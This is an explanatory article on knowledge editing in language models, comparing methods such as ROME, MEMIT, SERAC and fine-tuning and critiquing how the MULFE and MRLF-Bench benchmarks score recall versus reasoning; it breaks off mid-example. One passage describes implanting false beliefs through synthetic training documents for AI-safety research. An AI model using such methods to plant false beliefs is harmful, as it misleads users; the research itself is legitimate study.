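# Testing whether a knowledge edit to a language model generalises, from verbatim recall to multi-step reasoning

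## What a knowledge edit is and what it should change

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Training on a very large body of writing teaches it facts along with grammar, so a GPT model will follow "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The facts are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes what a trained model answers about a particular fact without training the whole model again, and each such change is a knowledge edit. An edit generalises if the model also gives the right answers to questions that the edit did not spell out. Most methods have performed poorly on such questions.

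A language model has no equivalent of a database row where someone can overwrite a fact. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, describes a fact as a pattern across billions of weights, each of which also plays a part in thousands of unrelated facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They ran the model on a factual prompt, scrambled the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 statements, middle-layer states at the end of the subject's name had a strong effect. Some weights therefore matter much more than others for a given fact, but they also serve other facts, which a careless change damages.

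People edit models for different reasons. One is that facts go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that still rates Theresa May above Boris Johnson as the likely British prime minister. Models also learn mistakes from their training text. Some researchers deliberately implant false facts as an experiment. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a model that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F and that gravity follows an inverse cube law, to see whether it would treat such claims as true or only repeat them. They are interested in AI safety, where control over what a model treats as true could be useful. Training a new model would fix outdated facts and many mistakes, but it costs too much to do for a single correction.

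### Triples and free text

An edit request is the new information that an editing method receives. In most research, it is a triple of subject, relation and object. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) represents an edit as a change to the object while the subject and relation stay fixed, as in (United Kingdom, prime minister, Theresa May → Boris Johnson).

New information rarely arrives as a triple. *MULFE* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for edits in ordinary prose, contrasts the two forms using a television series. The triple contains only the fact that *Ginny & Georgia* came out on Netflix, while the free-text request is a full sentence that also includes the creator, Sarah Lampert, and the release date, February 24, 2021. A model that has learned the sentence should be able to answer whether the series premiered before 2020, which it could not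 work out from the triple alone.

Take an invented passage about an invented reporter:

> Mara Lindqvist reported for the Northfield Gazette from 2016 to 2021 and for Harbour Radio in Oslo from 2021 to 2023.

Splitting this into triples gives (Mara Lindqvist, reported for, Northfield Gazette), (Mara Lindqvist, reported for, Harbour Radio) and (Harbour Radio, located in, Oslo). The triples leave out the dates, and so the order of the two jobs. Worse, the first two triples give different continuations of the same words, "Mara Lindqvist reported for".

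Wang and colleagues tested methods built for triples on prose. They used software to break 285 texts into triples, applied the edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and asked the edited models about 2,300 questions. With ROME and MEMIT, two methods that need triples, the model answered 20 and 19 percent of questions exactly right. Further training on the whole text raised this to 45 percent. The unedited model got 7 percent, or 60 percent with the text in its prompt. Some of the gap may come from the methods themselves, since the comparison changes both the method and the form of the request. But breaking text into triples does lose information, and Cao, Ji and colleagues (2025) add in *EvoEdit* that extraction tools also make errors, such as producing several redundant triples for one subject.

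### The families of methods

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, sort methods by whether they change the model's weights or leave them alone.

The simplest way to edit a model's knowledge is fine-tuning, which here means continuing to train the model on only the new fact. Mitchell and colleagues found that training on a single example tends to overfit, so the model learns little beyond that example and its answers to unrelated questions get worse. Fine-tuning itself may be only partly to blame. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes the poor results to unsuitable implementations, and found fine-tuning competitive when run in the standard way, in small batches drawn from the whole set of edits.

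Locate-then-edit methods change only the weights that seem to store the fact. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced, treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a store of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of activity that the subject's name produces, and the value v is a vector that makes the model produce the new object. ROME computes a new matrix W′ for which W′k = v, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. MEMIT spreads many such edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that do not affect preserved knowledge. There is some reason to doubt that locating a fact helps in choosing which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared how strongly the tracing method linked a fact to a layer with how well ROME worked there, and found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) across 652 facts in GPT-J.

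MEND, a method from Mitchell and colleagues, uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs changes to another network's weights. The hypernetwork takes the weight change that fine-tuning on one example would make and turns it into a more targeted one. It is trained on practice edits, with one penalty for wrong answers to related questions, such as rewordings, and another for any shift in the answers to unrelated questions.

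Memory methods leave the original weights unchanged. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, which stores a list of edits outside the model. A classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls under one of them. If the probability is at least one half, a small second model answers using the edit; otherwise the original model answers. Prompt methods are cruder and put the new fact into the model's prompt, sometimes with worked examples of how to use it.

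Synthetic document fine-tuning goes back to training the model, but with far more text. Slocum and colleagues begin with several paragraphs about a world in which the new fact is true. A language model proposes kinds of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for each kind, then writes and revises the documents. The researchers train the target model on 40,000 of these documents. They mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model tends to bring up the fact in answer to unrelated questions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines this method with prompting. The fact is stated in the prompt, the training documents take it for granted, and each fact needs only 200 to 500 documents.

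### The scope of an edit

One edit should change the answers to many questions. A model that has learned of Boris Johnson's appointment should handle "Who is the UK PM?" in any wording, but also "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and the true-or-false question whether Theresa May holds the post. In the SERAC paper, Mitchell and colleagues define an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. Write f for the model before the edit, f′ for the model after it, S for the scope, and a(x) for the answer to question x that is right if the edit is true. A perfect edit then satisfies two conditions:

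- f′(x) = a(x) for every x inside S
- f′(x) = f(x) for every x outside S

Yao and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues after them, use a simpler version in which every question inside the scope gets the answer in the edit request. This works for reworded questions but not for questions about the consequences of the edit. If the request teaches that Lindqvist reported for Harbour Radio, the right answer to "In which city did she work in 2022?" is Oslo, not Harbour Radio.

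Efficacy is the share of questions inside the scope that meet the first condition, and specificity, or locality, is the share of questions outside it that meet the second. Papers use these terms differently. Meng and colleagues reserve efficacy for the edited statement and score paraphrases separately. Yao and colleagues call those two scores reliability and generalization. Wang and colleagues count every question about the new information under efficacy, which fits the definition better.

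The second condition requires the old answer, whether or not it was correct, so an edit that leaves an old mistake in place still meets it. In practice, testers often score specificity by the share of correct answers, and the result then depends heavily on which questions they choose. On zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, GPT-2 XL got 24.2 percent of the unrelated questions right before editing and 23.2 percent after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning looked harmless. Meng and colleagues then ran the same comparison on CounterFact, a dataset they built with questions about neighbouring subjects. If an edit moves one landmark out of Seattle, for example, the questions cover other landmarks that are still there. On that measure, fine-tuning cut the score from 78.1 to 40.4 percent. Wang and colleagues instead test specificity on 400 questions that the model could already answer, so the score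 starts at 100 percent and any damage lowers it.

The difficult cases are close to the boundary of an edit's scope, on either side. "What team does Messi play for?" is clearly outside the scope of the Lindqvist passage. "Where was Mara Lindqvist born?" is also outside, but a clumsy method will change the answer because the question shares her name with the edit. "Did she change jobs before 2020?" is inside, though no sentence in the passage answers it directly. For some edits, the scope depends on further decisions. Slocum and colleagues ask whether the Earth's year changes length if gravity follows an inverse cube law, and they settle such questions in the background description before training.

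### Passing a test by repeating the edit

An edit could make a model complete the exact words "Mara Lindqvist reported for the" with "Northfield Gazette" and change nothing else. A naive test would use those same words to measure efficacy and a question about Messi's team to measure specificity, which is whether unrelated facts are left intact. The edit would score 100 percent on both, but the model still couldn't answer which newspaper employed Lindqvist in 2017.

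At least one published method has come close to this. GRACE stores edits in a codebook and looks them up while the model runs. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama-3-8b with edits from CounterFact, using the scoring that is normal in editing papers. It scored 100 percent when the prompt repeated the wording of the edit, but 0.8 percent when the prompt was a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues list the use of identical prompts for editing and testing among several faults, some of them in the scoring, that helped produce reported success rates of about 96 percent. In a more realistic test, six methods averaged 38.5 percent.

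A model can also repeat the edit too freely. After Meng and colleagues used MEND to insert the false claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. Fine-tuned GPT-J passed every test on the edited statements and 97 percent on paraphrases, but it got nearly 90 percent of the neighbouring prompts wrong. Locate-then-edit methods have a narrower version of this fault. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models edited with MEMIT about the same subject but a different relation, and in 70 to 75 percent of cases the models favoured the object from the edit. The figure was about 20 percent for a different subject with the same relation. Such a model might name Harbour Radio as Lindqvist's birthplace, and the edit would still pass a test that covered only her employers.

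Ye and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an edit may not generalise. Fitting the edited text fixes the probabilities of the words in that text. A question that never appears there has probability zero under the text's distribution, so the fit doesn't constrain its answer. Many different models, possibly infinitely many, can reproduce the passage perfectly yet answer other questions differently. Which one results depends on the starting model and the tendencies of the editing method. Testers can distinguish these models only by asking further questions, which need to vary in how far they depart from the text. Cao and colleagues therefore grade their questions in four ranks, from verbatim recall to reasoning.

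### Why benchmarks use false facts

A correct answer is evidence for an edit only if the model would have answered incorrectly before it. Earlier benchmarks often tested changes to which the model already gave a high probability. Meng and colleagues therefore filled CounterFact with 21,919 records of false facts, such as the one about Curie, for testing what are called counterfactual edits. An edit counts as successful if the model then gives the false object a higher probability than the true one, which unedited GPT-2 XL did in 22 percent of cases. For free text, Cao and colleagues used a language model to turn entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into sentences, then had the sentences rewritten to make them false. The resulting 16,835 passages should not have appeared in a model's training data.

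A false claim about a real person and a claim about an invented one test different things. The Curie edit conflicts with what the model has already read about Curie, so if it fails, the model may not have learned the new fact, or may have learned it but still answer with the old one. The model has no earlier facts about Lindqvist to replace, so that passage tests whether it can learn and use something new, but gives little evidence about whether it can replace what it knew.

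In counterfactual benchmarks, the question that scores an edit always calls for the edited answer, so a system that applies a stored edit every time is not penalised. Singh measured this gap by trying every action open to a memory-based editor on 1,689 such questions: reciting the stored edit, reasoning over the retrieved text, or ignoring both and letting the model answer unaided. Letting the model answer unaided was never the only action that worked. After Singh removed the relevant edit from memory for half the questions, it was the only action that worked on some. CounterFact includes prompts about neighbouring subjects, which penalise an edit that spreads too far, but a tester who reports only the score on the edited facts will miss this damage.

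## Four ranks of question about one edited passage

Cao and colleagues published their graded questions as a benchmark called MRLF-Bench, short for Multi-Rank Lifelong Free-text Editing Benchmark. Each edited passage comes with eight questions, two at each of four ranks, and the ranks differ in how far a question departs from the passage. In the invented passage from the previous section, Mara Lindqvist reported for the Northfield Gazette from 2016 to 2021 and for Harbour Radio in Oslo from 2021 to 2023. Questions about it could run as follows:

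- Rank 1, verbatim recall: "Mara Lindqvist reported for the ___ from 2016 to 2021." (Northfield Gazette)
- Rank 2, paraphrase: "Which newspaper did Mara Lindqvist write for?" (Northfield Gazette)
- Rank 3, constrained question: "Who employed Mara Lindqvist in 2018?" (Northfield Gazette)
- Rank 4, reasoning: "How long did Mara Lindqvist stay with her second employer?" (two years)

Rank 1 uses cloze questions, which are sentences from the passage with a gap to fill, so the model only has to reproduce a fragment of text. Rank 2 questions test the same fact in different words. The year in the rank 3 question, 2018, does not appear in the passage, so the model has to recognise that it falls within the first job. "Harbour Radio" would be wrong, although Lindqvist did work there. To answer the rank 4 question, the model must identify the second employer, recall both dates and subtract one from the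 other. Cao and colleagues illustrate rank 4 with the same kind of question, about how long someone spent at their next workplace.

The first three questions deliberately share the answer "Northfield Gazette". If a model fills the gap correctly but gets the 2018 question wrong, its difficulty can't be in producing that name. Published benchmarks don't hold the answer fixed, which makes their scores harder to compare across ranks.

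Another question that calls for reasoning is "In which country did Mara Lindqvist work in 2022?" The passage mentions Oslo but not Norway, so the model has to combine the edit with what it already knew. Someone who had never heard of Oslo could still work out the two years at Harbour Radio, but not the country. Cao and colleagues define rank 4 as reasoning over clues in the new text, which fits the Harbour Radio question better than the country question. A tester should treat the two kinds of question separately, because a model might answer one correctly and fail the other.

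### What Bloom and Piaget can justify

MRLF-Bench is based on MULFE, the prose-editing benchmark from Wang and colleagues, and four researchers worked on both. MULFE has three levels. Levels 1 and 2 match ranks 1 and 2, and level 3 covers all questions that need reasoning or summarising. One of its passages reports that Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan became president of the United Arab Emirates after his predecessor died. The level 1 question leaves a blank for the country's name, the level 2 question is who won the election, and the level 3 question is which event led to the election. MRLF-Bench mainly differs by adding a separate rank for questions with a condition attached.

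Wang and colleagues were inspired by Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme for sorting what teachers want students to learn. According to Krathwohl's *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002), it began because Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, wanted universities to save work by sharing exam questions. The 1956 version had six categories, from Knowledge and Comprehension up to Synthesis and Evaluation. Its creators, including Krathwohl, assumed that a student had to master each category before the next. The 2001 revision dropped that strict requirement and let the categories overlap. For example, explaining something, in the second category, can be more complex than carrying out a routine procedure, in the third.

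Bloom's taxonomy gives a good reason to test more than recall. Krathwohl reports that when people used it to classify school curricula and exams, they almost always found too much weight on remembering. Early editing benchmarks had the same imbalance. But the taxonomy gives little support for ordering the higher ranks. In the revised version, recalling belongs to Remember, while interpreting, summarising, inferring, comparing and explaining all belong to Understand. A paraphrased question and a question that needs an inference therefore fall into the same category. Wang and colleagues accept that their levels cover only remembering and understanding, so the taxonomy supports only the boundary between level 1 and the levels above it.

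Even with human students, a question's category is an unreliable guide to its difficulty. *Development and Test-Item Analysis of a Freely Available 1900-Item Question Bank* gives average difficulty indices for questions for rheumatology trainees. By the usual convention, the index is the share of people who answer correctly. It was 0.68 for Knowledge and 0.72 for Comprehension, so Comprehension, supposedly the higher category, was slightly easier, although the figure for Evaluation was only 0.41. *Relationships between Bloom’s taxonomy, judges’ estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties*, a study of ten medical schools mostly in the Brazilian state of São Paulo, found that experts' expectations matched the real difficulty of 54 percent of questions. However, *Low-Stakes, Growth-Oriented Testing in Large-Enrollment General Chemistry 1* reports that the categories of a different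 scheme, Marzano's taxonomy, did form a hierarchy. Whether categories match an order of difficulty therefore has to be measured for each test.

Cao and colleagues appeal instead to Jean Piaget, who held that human thinking develops through qualitatively different stages. This is a weaker foundation, because Piaget's theory describes how children's thinking changes over years, whereas the four ranks sort questions that one model answers at one time. Cao and colleagues don't match the ranks to Piaget's stages or derive them from his theory, and the benchmark would be the same without it. *Towards Meta-Cognitive Knowledge Editing for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) draws on a third area of psychology, the study of how people monitor their own thinking, and defines three quite different levels for models that handle images as well as text. At the top level, the model must judge whether noisy new information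 should replace what it already knows. Since psychology can support many different rankings, the choice between them has to rest on how models perform.

### Writing the questions

The false passages that Cao and colleagues generated from Wikidata average 142 words and cover fields where facts change often, such as sport, media, education and politics. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 33,670 questions for each rank, about 135,000 in all, and then checked the questions by hand.

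Rank 1 questions average 40 words, against 10 or 11 at the other ranks, because each includes a stretch of the passage around the gap, which gives the model more context. Their answers average 1.5 words, compared with 3.6 at ranks 2 and 3 and 4.5 at rank 4.

Wang and colleagues used much shorter passages, about two sentences each. GPT-4 wrote 10 to 20 questions for each passage and assigned each question a level. One researcher then removed about a quarter of the questions, for example because they made no sense without the passage, and moved about 40 percent of the rest to a different level. A second researcher agreed with 91 percent of the resulting levels, and the two settled the others by discussion. This left 436 questions at level 1, 910 at level 2 and 954 at level 3.

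Two people could mostly agree on a question's level, but GPT-4 often chose a different one, even with definitions and examples in its instructions. Cao and colleagues don't report how many questions changed rank when they checked GPT-4o-mini's work. If GPT-4o-mini made mistakes at a similar rate, the ranks in MRLF-Bench depend heavily on how thorough that check was.

Wang and colleagues admit that the boundaries between their levels are not strict, and their examples show this. One passage introduces *Warrior Nun* as an American fantasy drama series created by Simon Barry. A level 2 question leaves a gap for Barry's name in a sentence that follows the original almost word for word. A level 3 question asks, "What genre does the streaming television series Warrior Nun belong to?", but the answer, "Fantasy drama", is in the passage and finding it takes no obvious reasoning. The level 2 question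 about the Emirati president includes the date of the election, and a strict reader of MRLF-Bench's definitions might put it at level 3.

### Exact match, perplexity and BLEU

The two benchmarks also score answers differently. Wang and colleagues use exact match, which is the share of questions where the model's answer is identical to the reference answer:

EM = (number of identical answers) / (number of questions)

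The model generates its answer by choosing the most probable next word at each step. This is stricter than the teacher forcing used in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), where the model predicts each word of the answer given the correct earlier words. Exact match is easy to interpret, but it marks "2 years" wrong when the reference is "two years".

Both teams also report perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the reference answers. Write p(a | q) for the probability that the model gives to reference answer a after question q, and N for the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in all the answers. Then

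PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(a | q))

A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means its uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely options. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing perplexity between models because different models split text into tokens differently.

Cao and colleagues rejected exact match because their answers vary from single words to full sentences. Their main measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that researchers developed for machine translation. In its standard form,

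BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four neighbouring words. B is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference.

For answers of a few words, the BLEU score depends heavily on details that Cao and colleagues leave out. Suppose the reference is "two years" and the model answers "three years". Half of the words match, so a version of BLEU that counts only single words gives this wrong answer 50 points. A version that also counts pairs gives it zero, unless it adjusts for zero counts (smoothing). When each answer is scored separately, standard BLEU without smoothing gives zero to any answer shorter than four words, even a perfect one.

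Cao and colleagues can't have scored word sequences that way. Rank 1 answers average 1.5 words and each has at least one, so at most one in six can have four or more. That would limit rank 1 scores to about 17, but they report scores of up to 86. They must have used shorter sequences, smoothing, some way of pooling the answers, or units smaller than words. Without knowing which, we can't easily tell how much of a score of 56 comes from correct answers and how much from wrong ones that share a few words with the reference.

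BLEU can also score correct answers too low. For example, "twenty-four months" scores zero against "two years". *AnyEdit++* (2026) still uses BLEU for edits in long texts but pairs it with BERT Score, which compares meanings, and notes that BLEU favours exact matching. Because the answers in MRLF-Bench are so short, reporting exact match alongside BLEU would also have been informative.

### MULFE and the in-context ceiling

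A low score on a reasoning question can mean that the edit failed, or that the model couldn't have answered such a question anyway. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues gave the unedited model the passage in its prompt and asked the same questions. Its score is an in-context ceiling, which measures how well the model does when it can read the new information instead of recalling it. Their main results, from 2024, are for GPT-J. They edited one passage at a time and chose the fine-tuning settings that gave the highest efficacy while keeping more than 90 percent of unrelated answers intact.

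| GPT-J, exact match (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Passage in the prompt (ceiling) | 85 | 70 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning | 76 | 53 | 24 |
| SIDE | 73 | 60 | 36 |
| MEMIT | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning, share of ceiling | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| SIDE, share of ceiling | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The fine-tuned model's score falls from 76 percent on recall (level 1) to 24 percent on reasoning (level 3), while the ceiling falls from 85 to 39. If the model had reached the same share of the ceiling at level 3 as at level 1, it would still have scored only about 35 percent. So roughly four-fifths of the 52-point fall comes from the questions and how they are scored, and the rest comes from the edit helping less with reasoning than with recall. Subtracting the few questions that GPT-J could answer before editing makes this second part slightly larger,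 with shares of 0.88, 0.72 and 0.53.

Part of the fall in the ceiling probably comes from scoring by exact match. A question about a cause or purpose can have many correct answers, and a model reading the passage may give a different one from the reference. Dividing by the ceiling cancels some of this effect, since the same strictness affects both scores.

Fine-tuning can exceed the ceiling, which is the model's score with the passage in its prompt. On GPT2-XL, a smaller and older model, fine-tuning reached 68 percent at level 1, compared with 60 percent for the model with the passage in its prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GPT2-XL's weak use of context. They also changed the task for GPT-2 models by giving them the words before each gap as the start of the answer, so a model that has memorised the passage can continue reciting it.

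Memorising the passage doesn't guarantee correct answers even at level 1. The fine-tuned GPT-J had a perplexity of 1.00 on the passage, meaning it predicted practically every word with certainty, but it still got a quarter of the cloze questions wrong.

SIDE, a method from the same paper, makes use of the gap between the ceiling and fine-tuning. It first picks out the names, dates and other entities in a passage and generates a practice question for each. The unedited model then answers with the passage in its prompt, and the edited model learns to give similar answers without it. To strengthen the influence of the passage, SIDE compares the predictions that the unedited model makes with and without it, and sets the target to

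log p_target = (1 + λ) × log p(with passage) − λ × log p(without passage)

with λ = 0.6. This pushes up the answers that the passage makes more likely. The training combines three aims, which are to reproduce the passage, to imitate these targets and to give the reference answers to the practice questions.

There are two reasons to be careful about concluding that SIDE has nearly solved the problem, even though it reached 0.93 of the ceiling on level 3. The first is that this score doesn't hold across models. On LLaMA-2, with seven billion weights, SIDE reached 0.89 of the ceiling at levels 1 and 2 and 0.84 at level 3. That is still much better than fine-tuning, which fell to 0.64, but SIDE now does worst on the reasoning questions.

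The other is the source of the gain. When Wang and colleagues removed the imitation step and kept the practice answers, GPT-J still scored 36 percent at level 3. When they kept the imitation step and removed the practice answers, it scored 25 percent, about the same as fine-tuning. Training on practice answers accounts for most of the improvement, and some practice questions closely resemble the test. For *Warrior Nun*, the question generator produced "Who created Warrior Nun?", which has the same answer as the level 2 cloze. SIDE's score may reflect more flexible use of the passage or practice on similar questions.

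MEMIT's scores, by contrast, are low and almost the same across question levels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the information lost in cutting the text into triples. One of their tools reduced the sentence about *Warrior Nun* to three fragments, "Warrior Nun is American fantasy drama", "Warrior Nun is fantasy drama" and "Nun is American". These omit Simon Barry, so no method could have used them to teach the model who created the series, whatever the level of question. The pattern of scores also depends on the extraction tool. The figures in the table come from generating a question for every entity, but with another tool MEMIT's scores fell clearly, from 23 to 11 to 9 percent. The similar scores in the table therefore don't show that MEMIT handles reasoning as well as recall.

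### MRLF-Bench on LLaMA-3

The method that Cao and colleagues tested on their own benchmark, EvoEdit, is fine-tuning with two additions. While the model trains on a passage, EvoEdit adds small random noise to the vectors that represent its words, to discourage the model from relying on the exact sequence. To limit forgetting, it then estimates how much each weight matrix θ matters to the new passage, using |θᵀ ∂L/∂θ|. This approximates how much the training loss L would change if the matrix were set to zero. For the most important matrices, EvoEdit mixes old weights back in:

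θ_new = β θ_original + γ θ_previous + η θ_current, with β + γ + η = 1

The "previous" weights are those from before the latest round of edits. Cao and colleagues edited in rounds of 50 passages. For LLaMA-3, the newest of their four models, they report these scores for the last round:

| LLaMA-3, BLEU | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 62 | 26 | 34 | 28 |
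| Fine-tuning | 86 | 50 | 55 | 51 |
| EvoEdit | 86 | 56 | 61 | 56 |

The scores stop falling after rank 1. Constrained questions are slightly easier than paraphrases, and reasoning questions are about as hard as paraphrases. Rank 3 also scored higher than ranks 2 and 4 on LLaMA-2, GPT-J and GPT-2, both before editing and after EvoEdit. Perplexity after EvoEdit follows the same pattern, except that rank 4 is slightly harder than rank 2.

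The score of 62 before any editing is surprising, because the model had never seen these passages and their content is false. One likely reason is that a rank 1 question includes much of the passage. If the gap falls in "Harbour ___ in Oslo", a model can guess "Radio" without knowing anything about Lindqvist. Rewriting may also have left parts of each passage true, and BLEU may count partial matches. Unedited GPT-J scored 43 at rank 1 here, while on MULFE it filled 8 percent of the gaps exactly. The passages and the scoring both differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation matters most.

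Before editing, LLaMA-3 already scored 36 points higher at rank 1 than at rank 2, so the 30-point gap after editing with EvoEdit doesn't show that it memorised the passage better than it understood it. EvoEdit added 25 points at rank 1 and between 27 and 30 at each of the other ranks, which gives no sign that the edit helped recall more than reasoning. MULFE's scores, by contrast, were almost level before editing and spread apart afterwards. Cao and colleagues didn't test the unedited model with the passage in its prompt, so we can't tell how much room for improvement was left at each rank.

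It is also unclear how much EvoEdit's additions contribute. On LLaMA-3, its advantage over plain fine-tuning was about 6 points at each of ranks 2 to 4 and almost nothing at rank 1. This is the pattern the noise should produce. On GPT-J the pattern was reversed, with a gain of 22 points at rank 1 and 2 to 4 points at the higher ranks. On GPT-2, plain fine-tuning did better at every rank. In a separate experiment, removing each addition in turn lowered scores by about 1 to 2 points. However, average scores in that experiment were 87 to 89, while EvoEdit never averages more than about 71 in the main results, and Cao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

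Locate-then-edit methods did far worse. After AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3 scored 26, 11, 15 and 13 on the four ranks, well below the unedited model, and its average perplexity rose from 24 to more than 4,000. These edits had damaged the model's basic ability to produce language, so the differences between ranks are not useful evidence about generalisation.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the model retained earlier edits after 2,500 edits in total. EvoEdit's scores on passages from earlier rounds, averaged across the four ranks, were between 37 and 42. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't name the base model. LLaMA-3 averages about 38 before editing and 65 on passages it has just learned, so if it was the base model, it had lost nearly everything from earlier rounds, including the round immediately before the last. GPT-2 averages 20 before editing and 47 after, so it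 would have kept most of what it learned.

### Whether the ranks form one scale

The term "ranks" suggests that a model must be able to answer questions at one rank before it can answer those at the next, and that each rank is harder than the one below. These are separate claims, and the evidence for both is mixed.

If the first were true, a model that gave the right rank 4 answer about a passage would also get the lower ranks right for the facts involved. Psychologists call this a Guttman scale. Testing it means counting, for each passage, how often a model succeeds at a higher rank after failing at a lower one. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues publish this count; they report only averages over many passages.

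There are good reasons to expect exceptions. People often remember what a text said but not how it said it, and a model could likewise know who employed Lindqvist in 2018 without being able to fill a gap in the original sentence. Some dependencies are more plausible. Constrained and reasoning questions usually reword the passage, so a model that can't handle a paraphrase will struggle with them. But rank 4 need not involve rank 3. For example, "How many employers does the passage mention for Lindqvist?" requires counting but sets no condition to satisfy. A reasoning question presupposes the particular facts that go into its answer.

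Some of the average scores are hard to explain if verbatim recall comes first. GPT-2 edited with EvoEdit scored 37 at rank 1 and between 49 and 53 at the other ranks. GPT2-XL edited with SIDE scored 17, 17 and 19 percent on MULFE's three levels, so recall was no better than reasoning. Neither result strictly disproves a cumulative scale, because the questions at each rank cover different details and BLEU may treat short answers differently from long ones.

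Wang and colleagues also found that recall and reasoning can respond differently to the same training. As they increased the amount of fine-tuning, efficacy generally improved and unrelated knowledge suffered, but at level 3 efficacy rose and then fell. They think damage to the model's general ability eventually outweighed what it gained from the passage. When they trained only one layer of GPT-J, the best layer for level 1 was earlier than the best layer for level 3. A tester who chooses the settings with the best recall may therefore choose worse ones for reasoning.

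The claim about difficulty has better support on MULFE. Even with the passage in the prompt, GPT-J's score fell from 85 to 70 to 39 percent, and LLaMA-2's from 91 to 80 to 57. But results within level 3 vary widely. Fine-tuned GPT-J was good at questions about nations and times, and at questions that needed only part of a location, such as which state the East Canyon Fire burned in. It was poor at questions about causes, purposes and types, and at reverse questions, where the model has to name a person from a description. Many of these answers appear in the passage, so difficulty seems to depend on the kind of answer required as well as the number of reasoning steps. On MRLF-Bench, LLaMA-3's scores don't follow the expected order after rank 1.

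The newest models tested were LLaMA-2 in MULFE and LLaMA-3 in MRLF-Bench, both far behind the frontier models of late 2026. The in-context ceiling at level 3 rose from 27 percent for GPT2-XL to 57 percent for LLaMA-2, and a current model would presumably answer most questions about a two-sentence passage correctly when it can read it. A large fall from rank 1 to rank 4 could then be attributed to the edit much more confidently. A tester would still need to measure the ceiling at every rank, and to use questions like the first three about Lindqvist, which all have the same answer.

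## Verbatim recall and the scoring of answers

A model recalls an edit verbatim if it can fill a gap in the edited text with the original words. Let x be the text without the missing piece, and let y be the missing piece, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_L. The model generates its own answer ŷ one token at a time. Testers normally use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token:

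ŷⱼ = the token v with the highest p(v | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ₋₁)

The prompt x uses the edit's exact wording and contains no part of the target answer y. The model passes if its answer ŷ is identical to y and it doesn't also give a different answer.

Many editing papers have used a weaker test of success than verbatim recall. Some check only that the new answer has become more probable than the old one. Others give the model the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each token of the answer, or check whether the answer appears anywhere in a long output.

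### Comparing two probabilities

CounterFact's efficacy score only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. One CounterFact edit changes Leonardo Balada's workplace from Pittsburgh to Paris. If the edited model gives Paris a probability of 2 percent, Pittsburgh 1 percent and New York 30 percent, the edit counts as a success, although the model would answer "New York". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes this comparison as the typical definition of success and requires an exact token match instead.

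Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with facts from zsRE and measured the gap between the log probabilities of the new and old answers. After edits with UltraEdit, the average gap was 2.95, which makes the new answer about 19 times as probable as the old one. When the model generated freely, it gave the new answer only 58.5 percent of the time. After edits with RLEdit, the new answer was about 3,500 times as probable, but the model gave it only 72.5 percent of the time. This can happen because a few very large gaps raise the average, or because a third answer is more probable than both.

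### Teacher forcing

Teacher forcing began as a training technique. In a test, it means giving the model the question and the correct answer together, then checking at each position which token the model finds most probable after the correct earlier ones. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, this takes a single pass through the model, whereas free generation produces each token from the ones before it. The usual score is the share of tokens that the model gets right:

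TF = (1/L) × (number of positions j where the most probable token after x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁ is yⱼ)

If the model gets a token wrong, the tester replaces it with the correct one before the next prediction, so the mistake can't spread.

Take the invented reporter again. The prompt is "Mara Lindqvist reported for" and the answer is "the Northfield Gazette". Suppose that each word is one token and that the edited model makes these predictions:

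| Text in front of the model | Most probable next word | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Lindqvist reported for | the | the |
| Mara Lindqvist reported for the | Guardian | Northfield |
| Mara Lindqvist reported for the Northfield | Gazette | Gazette |

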